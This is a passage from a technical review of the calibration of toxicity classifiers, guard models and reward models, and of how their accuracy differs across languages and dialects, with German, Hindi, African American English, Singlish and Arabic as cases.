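Unlike Perspective's scores, a guard model's score for "unsafe" looks like a simple probability. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 public test sets. They note that an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% is generally considered poor. On users' prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On models' answers, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project.

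The main fault was overconfidence. Several guard models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Good classification did not prevent this. On prompts designed to get around safety training, WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8% but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

Calibration also depended heavily on which model had written the answers. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. A policy's style changes during training, so a calibration check on its early answers may not hold for its later ones. The prompt affected the verdict on the answer too. When Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a blank space, which is equally harmless after any prompt, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

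Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reported an ECE of 0.0875 for their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability that the text is unsafe. The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as in Perspective's half-toxic dataset. In a stream where 5% of texts are unsafe, a correct ratio that LLaDA-Guard converts to 0.7 would again mean about an 11% chance that the text is unsafe.

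Neither paper breaks down its main calibration results by language. Liu and colleagues compare test sets, attacks and answering models, and Lek and colleagues give one overall figure for each guard model, even for the multilingual Qwen3Guard. An overall ECE of 0.14 could combine good calibration in English with very poor calibration in a language with few test examples. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to publish its performance separately for every language it supports.

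### Why comparisons between languages can mislead

One way to compare accuracy across languages is to translate a single test set into all of them, which should keep the topics, base rate and difficulty the same. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 prompts with answers in 17 languages, built from human-checked machine translations of English data and from natural conversations.

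Dan and colleagues warn that translation can add, strengthen or hide toxicity. If a translator softens 20 of 100 English insults until they are harmless, but the test set still labels all 100 "toxic", a perfect classifier would correctly pass those 20 and get a false-negative rate of 20%. Translated test sets, like translated training data, also lack insults native to the target language, so they can make a classifier look better than it is.

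One alternative is transcreation, in which native speakers rewrite each text to suit their own culture. Dan and colleagues list RTP-LX, which has transcreated prompts in 28 languages. They also list PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. Natural text contains the insults people actually use, but its topics and base rates of toxicity differ between languages, so comparisons lose the control that translation provides.

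It is uncertain how much bad translation matters. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined how 61 configurations of commercial language models answered harmful prompts in ten languages. They borrowed a method from educational testing that finds questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of pupils compared with equally able pupils in other groups. Their statistical model separates a language model's general safety, a prompt's difficulty in English, a language's overall difficulty, and a remainder specific to one prompt in one language. To put the languages on a common scale, they used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across them.

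Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that remainder. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases, and native speakers found others where the translation was perfect but the concept did not fit the culture. Zhang and colleagues studied refusals by language models, so the 1% may not apply to toxicity classifiers, where the exact strength of an insult matters more. Their check on the automatic grader also relied on Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

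Another measure needs no labels. *MrGuard* reports how often a guard model gives a prompt the same verdict in English and in another language. But a guard model that makes the same mistake in both languages counts as consistent, and when the verdicts differ, the measure does not show which is wrong.

Annotators disagree even within one language. Vidgen and colleagues had five people label the 1,000 British tweets after weeks of training, yet one marked 12 as toxic and another marked 103. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

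If the annotators for one language are stricter than those for another, the classifier's error rates will differ even if it treats the two languages identically. Suppose it flags 60 of 1,000 comments. Lenient annotators call 50 comments toxic, all of them among the 60, so the false-negative rate is zero and the false-positive rate is about 1%. Strict annotators call 100 comments toxic, including all 60, so the classifier misses 40% of them and has no false positives. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened with Perspective because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

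Small test sets add random error. With only 100 toxic comments in a language, a measured false-negative rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 50%. A gap of five percentage points between two languages with test sets this small could easily be due to chance.

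## Measured differences between languages

Toxicity classifiers can both overestimate and underestimate toxicity. Perspective scored harmless German text too high and almost completely missed a common Hindi insult. In tests of guard models from 2025 and 2026, the gap in F1 between English and another language ranged from about one percentage point to more than seventy. All of these figures are for the classifiers themselves, not for models trained with them as rewards.

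### High scores for German

Nogara and colleagues ran three collections of text through Perspective. The first had about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, sent between 2018 and 2021 and scored in September 2022. The median toxicity score was 0.075 for tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 for tweets from the other countries. The second had 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, scored in late 2023, with medians of 0.132 for German and 0.026 for Italian. The third included summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English, and the German summaries again scored higher.

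Nogara and colleagues tested whether German tweets about vaccines scored higher than Italian ones because German speakers were ruder. They translated the German tweets into English with the program Argos Translate and scored them again, and the median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the median difference between a German tweet and its translation was 0.085. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero.

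A difference of 0.085 is a modest penalty when the reward is 1 − p, but it matters more near a moderator's threshold. Ten times as many tweets scored above 0.7 in German as in English translation. Across the thresholds Nogara and colleagues tried, the median increase was 430%, or more than five times as many tweets. Most of the translations score near zero, so the factor of ten probably depends on a small number of English tweets, and the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

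In the first collection, the German-speaking countries' scores also clustered on a few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, which made up more than 10% of their results. Scores from the other countries formed a smooth curve. The letters ä, ö and ü were not the cause, since tweets with and without such characters had medians of 0.08 and 0.07 and both showed the clusters, while Swedish tweets showed none. Nogara and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores, but neither did better than chance.

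Thousands of different tweets received the same score to eight decimals. Real differences in rudeness would not cause this, so it looks like a fault inside Perspective. The ties also limit what a developer could repair afterwards, because subtracting a constant from every German score would not break them.

### Could translation explain the gap?

*HaloGuard 1.0* notes that language models tend to translate slang into clean, formal prose unless told not to. If Argos Translate similarly cleaned up German insults, the English scores would be too low and the gap would look larger than it is.

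Several results suggest that softening in translation is not the main explanation. The Italian tweets went through the same program, and their scores barely changed. Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, so that both versions had been through the translator, and report a similar gap without showing the figures. The Wikipedia summaries needed no translation, and encyclopaedia articles contain little abuse that a translator could remove. Still, Argos Translate may handle German slang worse than Italian slang, and no native speakers checked whether the pairs were equally rude, so softening could account for part of the 0.085.

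Nogara and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the difference from its translation. They concluded that Perspective overestimates toxic German tweets much more than mild ones. But the difference contains the German score, so the two would be correlated anyway. Let g be the German score and e the English one, with standard deviations σ_g and σ_e and correlation ρ. Then

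corr(g − e, g) = (σ_g − ρσ_e) / √(σ_g² + σ_e² − 2ρσ_gσ_e).

If the German and English scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the German score and the German-minus-English difference would be 1/√2, or 0.71. It would be 0.89 if the English scores were half as spread out as the German ones. The English scores bunch near zero, so a correlation of about 0.9 could arise even if high German scores were pure noise. Grouping the tweets by English score or by human labels would better test whether the error grows with toxicity. The comparison at the 0.7 threshold doesn't have this problem, because it only counts how many texts exceed the threshold in each language.

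The German result in *Aya Model* supports the same conclusion, since only 0.3% of its English prompts counted as toxic before translation. Both sets of results are several years old, and Perspective's scores can change a lot between versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The size of the German gap could therefore be quite different in 2026.

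### Abuse that Perspective missed

The Hindi insult that scored 0.10, against 0.97 for its English equivalent, comes from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021). The Hindi word was in Latin letters inside a short English sentence, as Indian social media users often write it, so the comparison doesn't show how well Perspective handled Hindi in its own script.

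Other pairs show a similar problem with Indian English words. Perspective scored a sentence 0.18 when it called journalists "presstitutes", but 0.71 when it called them "prostitutes in the press". Perspective also made the opposite error, scoring "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17.

Ghosh and colleagues then searched for such words systematically in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they collected words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They replaced "person" with each noun or name in 33 template sentences, such as "You are a person", and recorded how the score changed. They then grouped the words that had similar effects.

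In the Indian data, one group of words, including "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", raised the toxicity score, mostly in sentences that started with a middling score. Another group included slurs specific to India, which raised the score only weakly. A slur for supporters of the Congress Party had almost no effect.

To check these groups, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the identity words no more offensive than words that had little effect on Perspective, and the supposedly missed slurs more offensive than either. The pattern was less clear in Nigeria, where raters found the supposedly harmless group slightly more offensive than the supposedly missed slurs.

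A developer couldn't correct errors like the Indian ones by shifting all of a language's scores by the same amount, because lowering them would let more slurs through and raising them would penalise more harmless mentions of Muslims and Tamils.

### Test sets for many languages

Researchers now have several multilingual test sets, which measure different things. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides 34 functional tests for hate-speech classifiers across ten languages. A functional test is a group of sentences that checks one ability and has one correct label. For example, a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native-speaking experts wrote the 36,582 test cases by hand.

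This design shows what kind of mistake a classifier makes. A classifier that flags people for quoting hate speech to condemn it fails the counter-speech tests, though its overall F1 score might hardly change. Short invented sentences can't show how often such mistakes happen in real text, however. Röttger and colleagues found serious weaknesses in a multilingual classifier they trained in 2022, but that is weak evidence about current guard models.

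RTP-LX has about 1,000 prompts for each language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes them as either professional translations from English or prompts written by hand to draw out culture-specific toxicity. Native speakers labelled the prompts for insults, identity attacks, microaggressions and other harms, according to Dan and colleagues.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) measures the toxicity of what language models write, not the accuracy of classifiers. In its results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya 101 and Bloomz, all now old models, average toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch, and it fell as the resources available for a language increased. Classifier errors can distort any comparison that relies on automatic scores. If a classifier scores German 0.085 too high, a model will look more toxic in German even if it writes equally polite text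 in every language.

### Guard models by language

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the Qwen3Guard models with several others on RTP-LX prompts in 40 languages and on the answers from the 17-language PolyGuard test set. It gives separate results for the largest languages and an average for the rest. The table below combines some of these results with the two best-known results for Perspective. F1 scores are percentages. Qwen3Guard-8B appears twice, first with its "controversial" label counted as unsafe and then with it counted as safe.

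| Model | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, scored in 2023 | Median score, German vaccine tweets and their translations | 0.012 | German 0.132 |
| Perspective, published in 2021 | Score of one insulting sentence | 0.97 | With the Hindi word 0.10 |
| WildGuard | F1, RTP-LX prompts | 93.9 | Arabic 17.3; 30 others 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | F1, RTP-LX prompts | 50.0 | Arabic 46.6; 30 others 46.0 |
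| PolyGuard | F1, RTP-LX prompts | 91.2 | Arabic 84.9; 30 others 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, controversial = unsafe | F1, RTP-LX prompts | 92.1 | Arabic 88.4; 30 others 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, controversial = safe | F1, RTP-LX prompts | 74.8 | Arabic 43.5; 30 others 43.9 |
| WildGuard | F1, PolyGuard answers | 74.5 | Arabic 44.4; 8 others 58.8 |
| PolyGuard | F1, PolyGuard answers | 77.7 | Arabic 77.2; 8 others 74.9 |
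| Qwen3Guard-8B, controversial = unsafe | F1, PolyGuard answers | 78.4 | Arabic 77.2; 8 others 77.0 |

WildGuard, a classifier trained on English data, does very well on English prompts but fails on Arabic ones. Most RTP-LX prompts are meant to be toxic, so a very low F1 on them almost certainly means that the classifier missed many toxic prompts. If every prompt it flagged were toxic, WildGuard would have caught a share of the toxic prompts equal to F1/(2 − F1), which is about 89% in English and 9% in Arabic. A yes/no reward from such a classifier would treat nearly all toxic Arabic text as harmless.

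Llama Guard 3 has one of the smallest gaps between languages in the table, but only because its English score is also poor. Ranking the models by gap alone would place it above PolyGuard, which scores far higher in every language listed.

The treatment of the "controversial" label has a large effect on Qwen3Guard's F1 gap between English and the 30 other languages. The gap is 8 points when the label counts as unsafe and 31 points when it counts as safe. Counting it as safe can only remove flags, so the fall in F1 must come from missing more toxic prompts. The model seems to label many Arabic prompts "controversial" when it would label similar English ones "unsafe". The Qwen Team didn't say how its hybrid reward treated the label, and that choice could determine whether the reward penalises most toxic text outside English.

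The gaps between languages are much smaller on answers than on prompts, which is encouraging because a reward scores answers. On answers, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B score less than three points lower in the eight other languages than in English. The smaller gap may partly reflect easier text, since the PolyGuard answers come largely from translated English safety data, while the other test, RTP-LX, contains toxic language written or adapted for each culture.

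#### Disagreements between evaluations

Three teams tested PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B on the PolyGuard answers and disagree about which is better. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 77.6 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 74.0 for PolyGuard, and *BabelSafe* (2026) reports 71 and 57. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports the opposite order, with 71 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 87 for PolyGuard. Its scores average the F1 for safe and unsafe text, which changes the numbers but doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Comparisons between languages within one evaluation are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between scores from different papers.

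*BabelSafe* also tested guard models on queries that its pipeline generated directly in each target language. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of the unsafe queries and flagged 6% of the safe ones. After the pipeline rewrote the queries in professional or bureaucratic language, the model caught 4% of the unsafe queries and flagged none of the safe ones. The share of unsafe queries that PolyGuard caught fell from 67% to 21%. These results fit the suspicion that translated test sets make guard models look more accurate than they are. But the labels follow rules drawn from regional AI regulations, and most of the guard models had not received those rules, so some of the misses may be disagreements about policy. The figures are also averages over languages, so they don't show in which languages the misses occurred.

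### Languages with few resources

There is least evidence for the languages where one would expect the largest gaps. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English. Two families had F1 scores above 97 in English, but the paper warns that such scores do not carry over to low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions, so the worst errors may be in languages that nobody has tested.

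Large gaps between languages can be avoided. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a guard model for English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 on prompts was 89.1 in English and averaged 87.9 in the Indian languages, and on answers the scores were 89.4 and 88.4. *CREST* (2025) reports that its guard model did nearly as well in low-resource languages outside its training data as in those it was trained on. In both cases, the developers tested their own models.

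### Why classifiers are less accurate in some languages

The obvious explanation is the amount of training data. Chinese makes up 26.6% of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples, English 21.9% and Korean 9.9%. Ten more languages have between 2.5% and 5.4% each. The remaining 106 languages and dialects share 5.6%, which would be about 630 samples each if divided equally.

But the shares explain little about the results for individual languages. The table compares the shares with Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 scores on RTP-LX, counting "controversial" as unsafe.

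| Language | Share of training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 |
| English | 21.9% | 92.1 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 86.2 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 75.3 |
| Russian | 5.4% | 91.9 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 91.3 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 88.4 |
| French | 3.0% | 90.8 |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 88.9 |
| Italian | 2.7% | 88.0 |

French has less than a third as much data as Korean but a better score. Across these ten languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of the data and its F1 is only about 0.2. Indonesian has the lowest score by far, despite having more data than six of the others. PolyGuard also scores lowest on Indonesian among these languages (74.6), so the Indonesian prompts or their labels may be unusually difficult. Once a language has tens of thousands of samples, other factors seem to matter more than its exact share.

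The gap between English and other languages depends partly on the underlying language model. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 90.2 in English and 72.2 in the 30 other languages, a gap of 18 points. The gap is 12 points for the four-billion-parameter model and 8 points for the eight-billion-parameter one. All three were trained on the same samples. The larger models presumably learned more about the other languages in pretraining, so they can apply what they learned from Chinese and English labels more widely.

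Accuracy can be lower even in the language with the largest share of the data. The Qwen Team translated ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, into Chinese. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 fell from 82.8 on the English version to 78.7 on the Chinese one, counting "controversial" as safe in both. NemoGuard, a guard model from Nvidia, fell from 75.6 to 51.0. Translation errors could have lowered both Chinese scores, but they can't explain why NemoGuard lost six times as many points as Qwen3Guard-8B on the same texts.

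#### Machine-translated training text

Developers often fill gaps in their data with machine translation. The Qwen Team did this, and Stepanov and Smechov translated their data into 23 languages. Machine translation is cheap, but a classifier trained on translated data can learn the wrong patterns.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early version of a guard model for which the developers translated only the harmful half of their English training data. With no harmless examples in other scripts, the model learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. When trained with no multilingual data at all, the model missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. The developers later translated matching harmful and harmless texts for every language.

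They also found that a translation model sometimes refused to translate a harmful prompt and wrote a refusal in the target language instead. Their keyword filter looked for English refusals and missed one in Swahili. Such a refusal would enter the training data labelled as harmful, so the guard model could learn that polite refusals in Swahili are harmful. If that model were used as a reward, it would penalise refusals that the developer wants.

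Adding translated training data does not always make a classifier more accurate. On PolyGuard prompts, Stepanov and Smechov's English model got an F1 of 81, while their multilingual model, trained on more than twice as many examples, got 69. On answers, the two were about equal, at 81 and 82 respectively. The English model uses a larger encoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translated data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite better evidence from Singapore, where the developers of a local moderation classifier found that adding naively translated training data lowered its accuracy.

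#### Insults with no English equivalent

Translation from English can't supply words that English doesn't have. "Presstitutes" is a word from Indian political argument, and a classifier trained without examples of it labeled toxic is unlikely to give it a high toxicity score. A test set translated from English won't reveal this gap, because it lacks the word too.

None of this explains the German result well. German has plenty of text for pretraining, and a missing slur would make scores too low, not too high. An imbalance like the one in HaloGuard's early data could raise the scores of harmless German text, but there is no direct evidence that Perspective's training data had one. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure such a gap but can't trace its cause, because Jigsaw did not document its annotation.

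## Measured differences between dialects and in mixed-language text

Researchers have traced part of the classifiers' error on African American English (AAE) to the annotators. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave Perspective pairs of sentences with the same meaning, both harmless to AAE speakers. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 0.95. "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07, and an AAE greeting containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur scored 0.90. Google has since retrained Perspective, but developers still train classifiers on annotators' judgements, which are the paper's main subject.

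### How annotators label AAE

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 and the other with about 100,000. Twitter doesn't record dialect, so they estimated it with a program that recognises words typical of African American English (AAE) or of white Americans' English. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger set.

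The classifier trained on the first dataset flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive as offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the second dataset flagged 26.0% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called abusive as abusive, compared with 4.5% in white-aligned English.

Overall accuracy did not show the problem, because the first classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Annotators had labelled more than three quarters of the tweets in its dataset "offensive", and they applied that label to AAE tweets more often than to the rest, so a classifier that flags nearly all AAE tweets will usually agree with them. The dataset was built by searching Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, which would pick up AAE tweets that use such terms in a friendly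 way. By Chouldechova's formula, a difference in base rates alone would produce some of the gap in false positives, but these base rates come from the same annotators whose judgement is in doubt.

Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. On average, the first gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. When they grouped tweets by the author's self-reported race instead, the ratio fell from about 2 to 1.5, perhaps because African Americans don't write every tweet in AAE. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group. Sap and colleagues stated this assumption but did not test it.

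Their annotation experiment does not depend on this assumption, because the tweets stay the same and only the instructions change. They showed 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with five annotators per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. The third was told to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

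| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings for the first question, but only the instruction about race significantly affected the ratings for the second. A classifier trained on the first group's labels would therefore learn a stricter standard for AAE than one trained on the third group's labels for the same tweets.

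The experiment doesn't show which labels are right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Later work by Sap and others makes this less convincing as a full explanation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such annotators' labels would learn to penalise AAE speakers and miss abuse aimed at them.

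### Later audits of toxicity classifiers

A second 2019 study, by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in AAE than in standard American English. Evidence on classifiers that developers can download today is weaker. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through toxic-bert, an English classifier from Unitary. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard American English. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively.

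Ghimire had no toxicity labels and treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so some of the high scores may be correct. He also used the same kind of automatic dialect estimate as Sap and colleagues, and he tested a model whose developers now recommend a successor. The classifier's scores differed between the two groups of tweets, but his results don't show how much of the difference is error.

The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, while the average was 0.279, so a minority of tweets with very high scores must account for most of the gap between dialects. A developer could not remove that gap by subtracting the average difference of 0.131 from every AAE score, because this would push more than half of the scores below zero and leave the highest ones well above any reasonable threshold.

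### Preference reward models and AAE

The most detailed recent tests of AAE were run on preference reward models, not toxicity classifiers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, so its figures can't be used as error rates for a toxicity classifier.

One study used 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, after excluding programming questions. Two rule-based programs converted the examples into African American English (AAE). The first changes grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and the second respells words to match AAE pronunciation. AAE-speaking linguistics students had earlier rated the second program's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

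A reward model is accurate on an example if it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American English (AAE) versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. A policy trained on such scores could become less safe for AAE speakers even if it never learned to avoid their dialect.

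#### A preference that depends on the text

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the reward models score AAE lower than mainstream English when the content is the same. All 17 did on the converted text, with medium to large effects. Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03.

A repeat of the test used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets matched with a human translator's mainstream English versions. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine significantly favoured AAE, and two showed no clear preference. The values of d ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAE.

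The contrast may come from the direction of conversion. In the RewardBench pairs, the mainstream text is the original and a program made the AAE version. In most of the human-written pairs, the AAE tweet is the original. A reward model that slightly penalised any converted text would favour mainstream English in the first set and AAE in the second. The human-written pairs are also social media posts without prompts, whereas reward models learn from answers to prompts. Neither set consists of chatbot answers written by AAE speakers, which would be a more direct test.

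Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found an even less regular pattern in ten newer reward models. She used reasoning problems written in both standard American English and AAE, and paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. A reward model whose score depended only on meaning would give both versions the same reward, but eight of the ten gave them different rewards on average.

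For each of the ten reward models, which dialect scored higher depended on the topic. Across all ten, the standard English version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, while the African American English (AAE) version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. Maths showed no significant difference. Which dialect scored higher also changed with training. A reward model based on the original Llama 8B scored standard English 0.41 higher, while one based on the instruction-tuned version scored AAE 0.19 higher.

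| Test | What differs in dialect | Favours mainstream English | Favours AAE | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, converted text | The answer | 17 of 17 models | None | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | A post without a prompt | 6 of 17 | 9 of 17 | Up to 0.34 and 0.65 |
| Yang, reasoning problems | The question | Algorithms | Logic, planning | At most 0.25 |

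Yang also scored single words, or pieces of words, as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". So the penalties in longer texts can't be explained simply by lower scores for dialect words. But "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any dialect, so the result may reflect the odd prompt more than how AAE is scored.

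Together, the two papers support the claim that preference reward models' scores change with dialect even when the meaning stays the same, and that the size and direction of the change depend on the model, the topic and how the text was made. They do not support a general claim that reward models penalise AAE. The 4-point loss of accuracy is consistent across models, but the evidence for it comes entirely from machine-converted text.

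#### Replies in mainstream English

Mire and colleagues kept the prompt in African American English (AAE) and compared an AAE reply with a mainstream English one. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream reply higher, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85. This preference was about as strong when the prompt was in mainstream English, with effects between 0.39 and 0.96, so matching the user's dialect did little or nothing to raise an AAE reply's score.

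This preference could affect GRPO training. If a group contained answers in both AAE and mainstream English, the AAE answers would tend to get lower advantages. A difference that comes only from the question, as in Yang's test, would cancel because it would be the same for every answer in the group. However, neither paper trained a policy, and the AAE replies here were again machine-converted.

It is also unclear whether AAE speakers want AAE replies. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer might reasonably want replies in mainstream English, but would presumably want to choose that policy deliberately rather than have it result from a reward model.

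### Singlish and Arabic dialects

Singlish is the English-based vernacular of Singapore, where people also mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduced RabakBench, a set of 5,300 texts for testing safety classifiers on local language. On the Singlish texts, Amazon's commercial guardrail got an F1 of 71.2 for hateful content, 56.2 for violence and 29.8 for insults. Insults are the category closest to toxicity, but F1 doesn't show whether the guardrail missed them or flagged harmless banter. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out that the texts come from online forums. They therefore resemble conversations between people more than a chatbot's answers.

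*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGToxicGuard, a test that gives language models hateful statements in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil and measures how often their replies are hateful. SeaLLM, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave hateful replies to 2.9% of the English statements, 8.8% of the Singlish ones and 14.6% of the Tamil ones. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was zero in English and 2.4% in Singlish.

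Not every model fit this pattern. SEA-LION, another regional model, replied with hate less often in Singlish than in English, and GPT-4o mini almost never did in any language. GPT-4o mini also labelled every reply, including its own, so if it misses abuse in Singlish or Tamil, the true rates there are higher. These figures come from language models before any toxicity-based training. They suggest that a policy may start with more abuse to unlearn in the varieties where its classifier is least tested.

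Arabic has one written standard and many regional dialects, which differ in vocabulary and grammar. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three general language models to rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties, including nine of Arabic. They measured dialectal consistency as

1 − average of |accuracy in the standard variety − accuracy in a dialect|.

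For Arabic, the results were 98.7% for Aya-23, 98.0% for Phi-3 and 95.7% for Mistral NeMo, so accuracy on the dialects differed from accuracy on Standard Arabic by only 1 to 4 points on average. Two of the three models scored highest on North Mesopotamian Arabic rather than Standard Arabic.

A model can score 100% on this consistency measure even if every verdict changes between dialects, for example by getting half the statements wrong in Standard Arabic and the other half wrong in Egyptian Arabic. The models agreed with human ratings only about 49% of the time across all varieties. Faisal and colleagues made the Arabic versions by machine translation from English, so the statements contain few insults native to any Arabic dialect. The three models they tested are now old, and none is a dedicated guard model.

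### Code-switching and unfamiliar scripts

Researchers have measured very little about how toxicity classifiers perform on code-switched (mixed-language) text. Dan and colleagues conclude that mixed languages, mixed scripts and transliteration (writing a language in another language's letters) can weaken both toxicity detection and a model's tendency to refuse. The experiments they cite mostly measure refusal, and show that models give unsafe answers more often to mixed-language requests than to requests in one language. Sabadin and colleagues note that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text, so classifiers' false-positive and false-negative rates on it are unknown.

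Part of the difficulty comes from how models divide text into tokens. Common words in standard spelling are usually one token each, but other spellings are split into several. In Yang's example, "building" may be a single token while "buildin'" becomes three. AAE texts needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard equivalents. To test whether this caused the lower accuracy on AAE, Yang had nine language models read reasoning problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap between AAE and standard English grew in five models and shrank in four, so tokenization can't be the whole cause.

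With normal tokens, a simple classifier could also tell from a model's internal state whether the problem had been in AAE, with at least 99% accuracy. Developers build guard models from the same families of language models. If annotators' labels link AAE with toxicity, a guard model trained on them could use this dialect signal to learn the link.

#### Hindi in Latin letters

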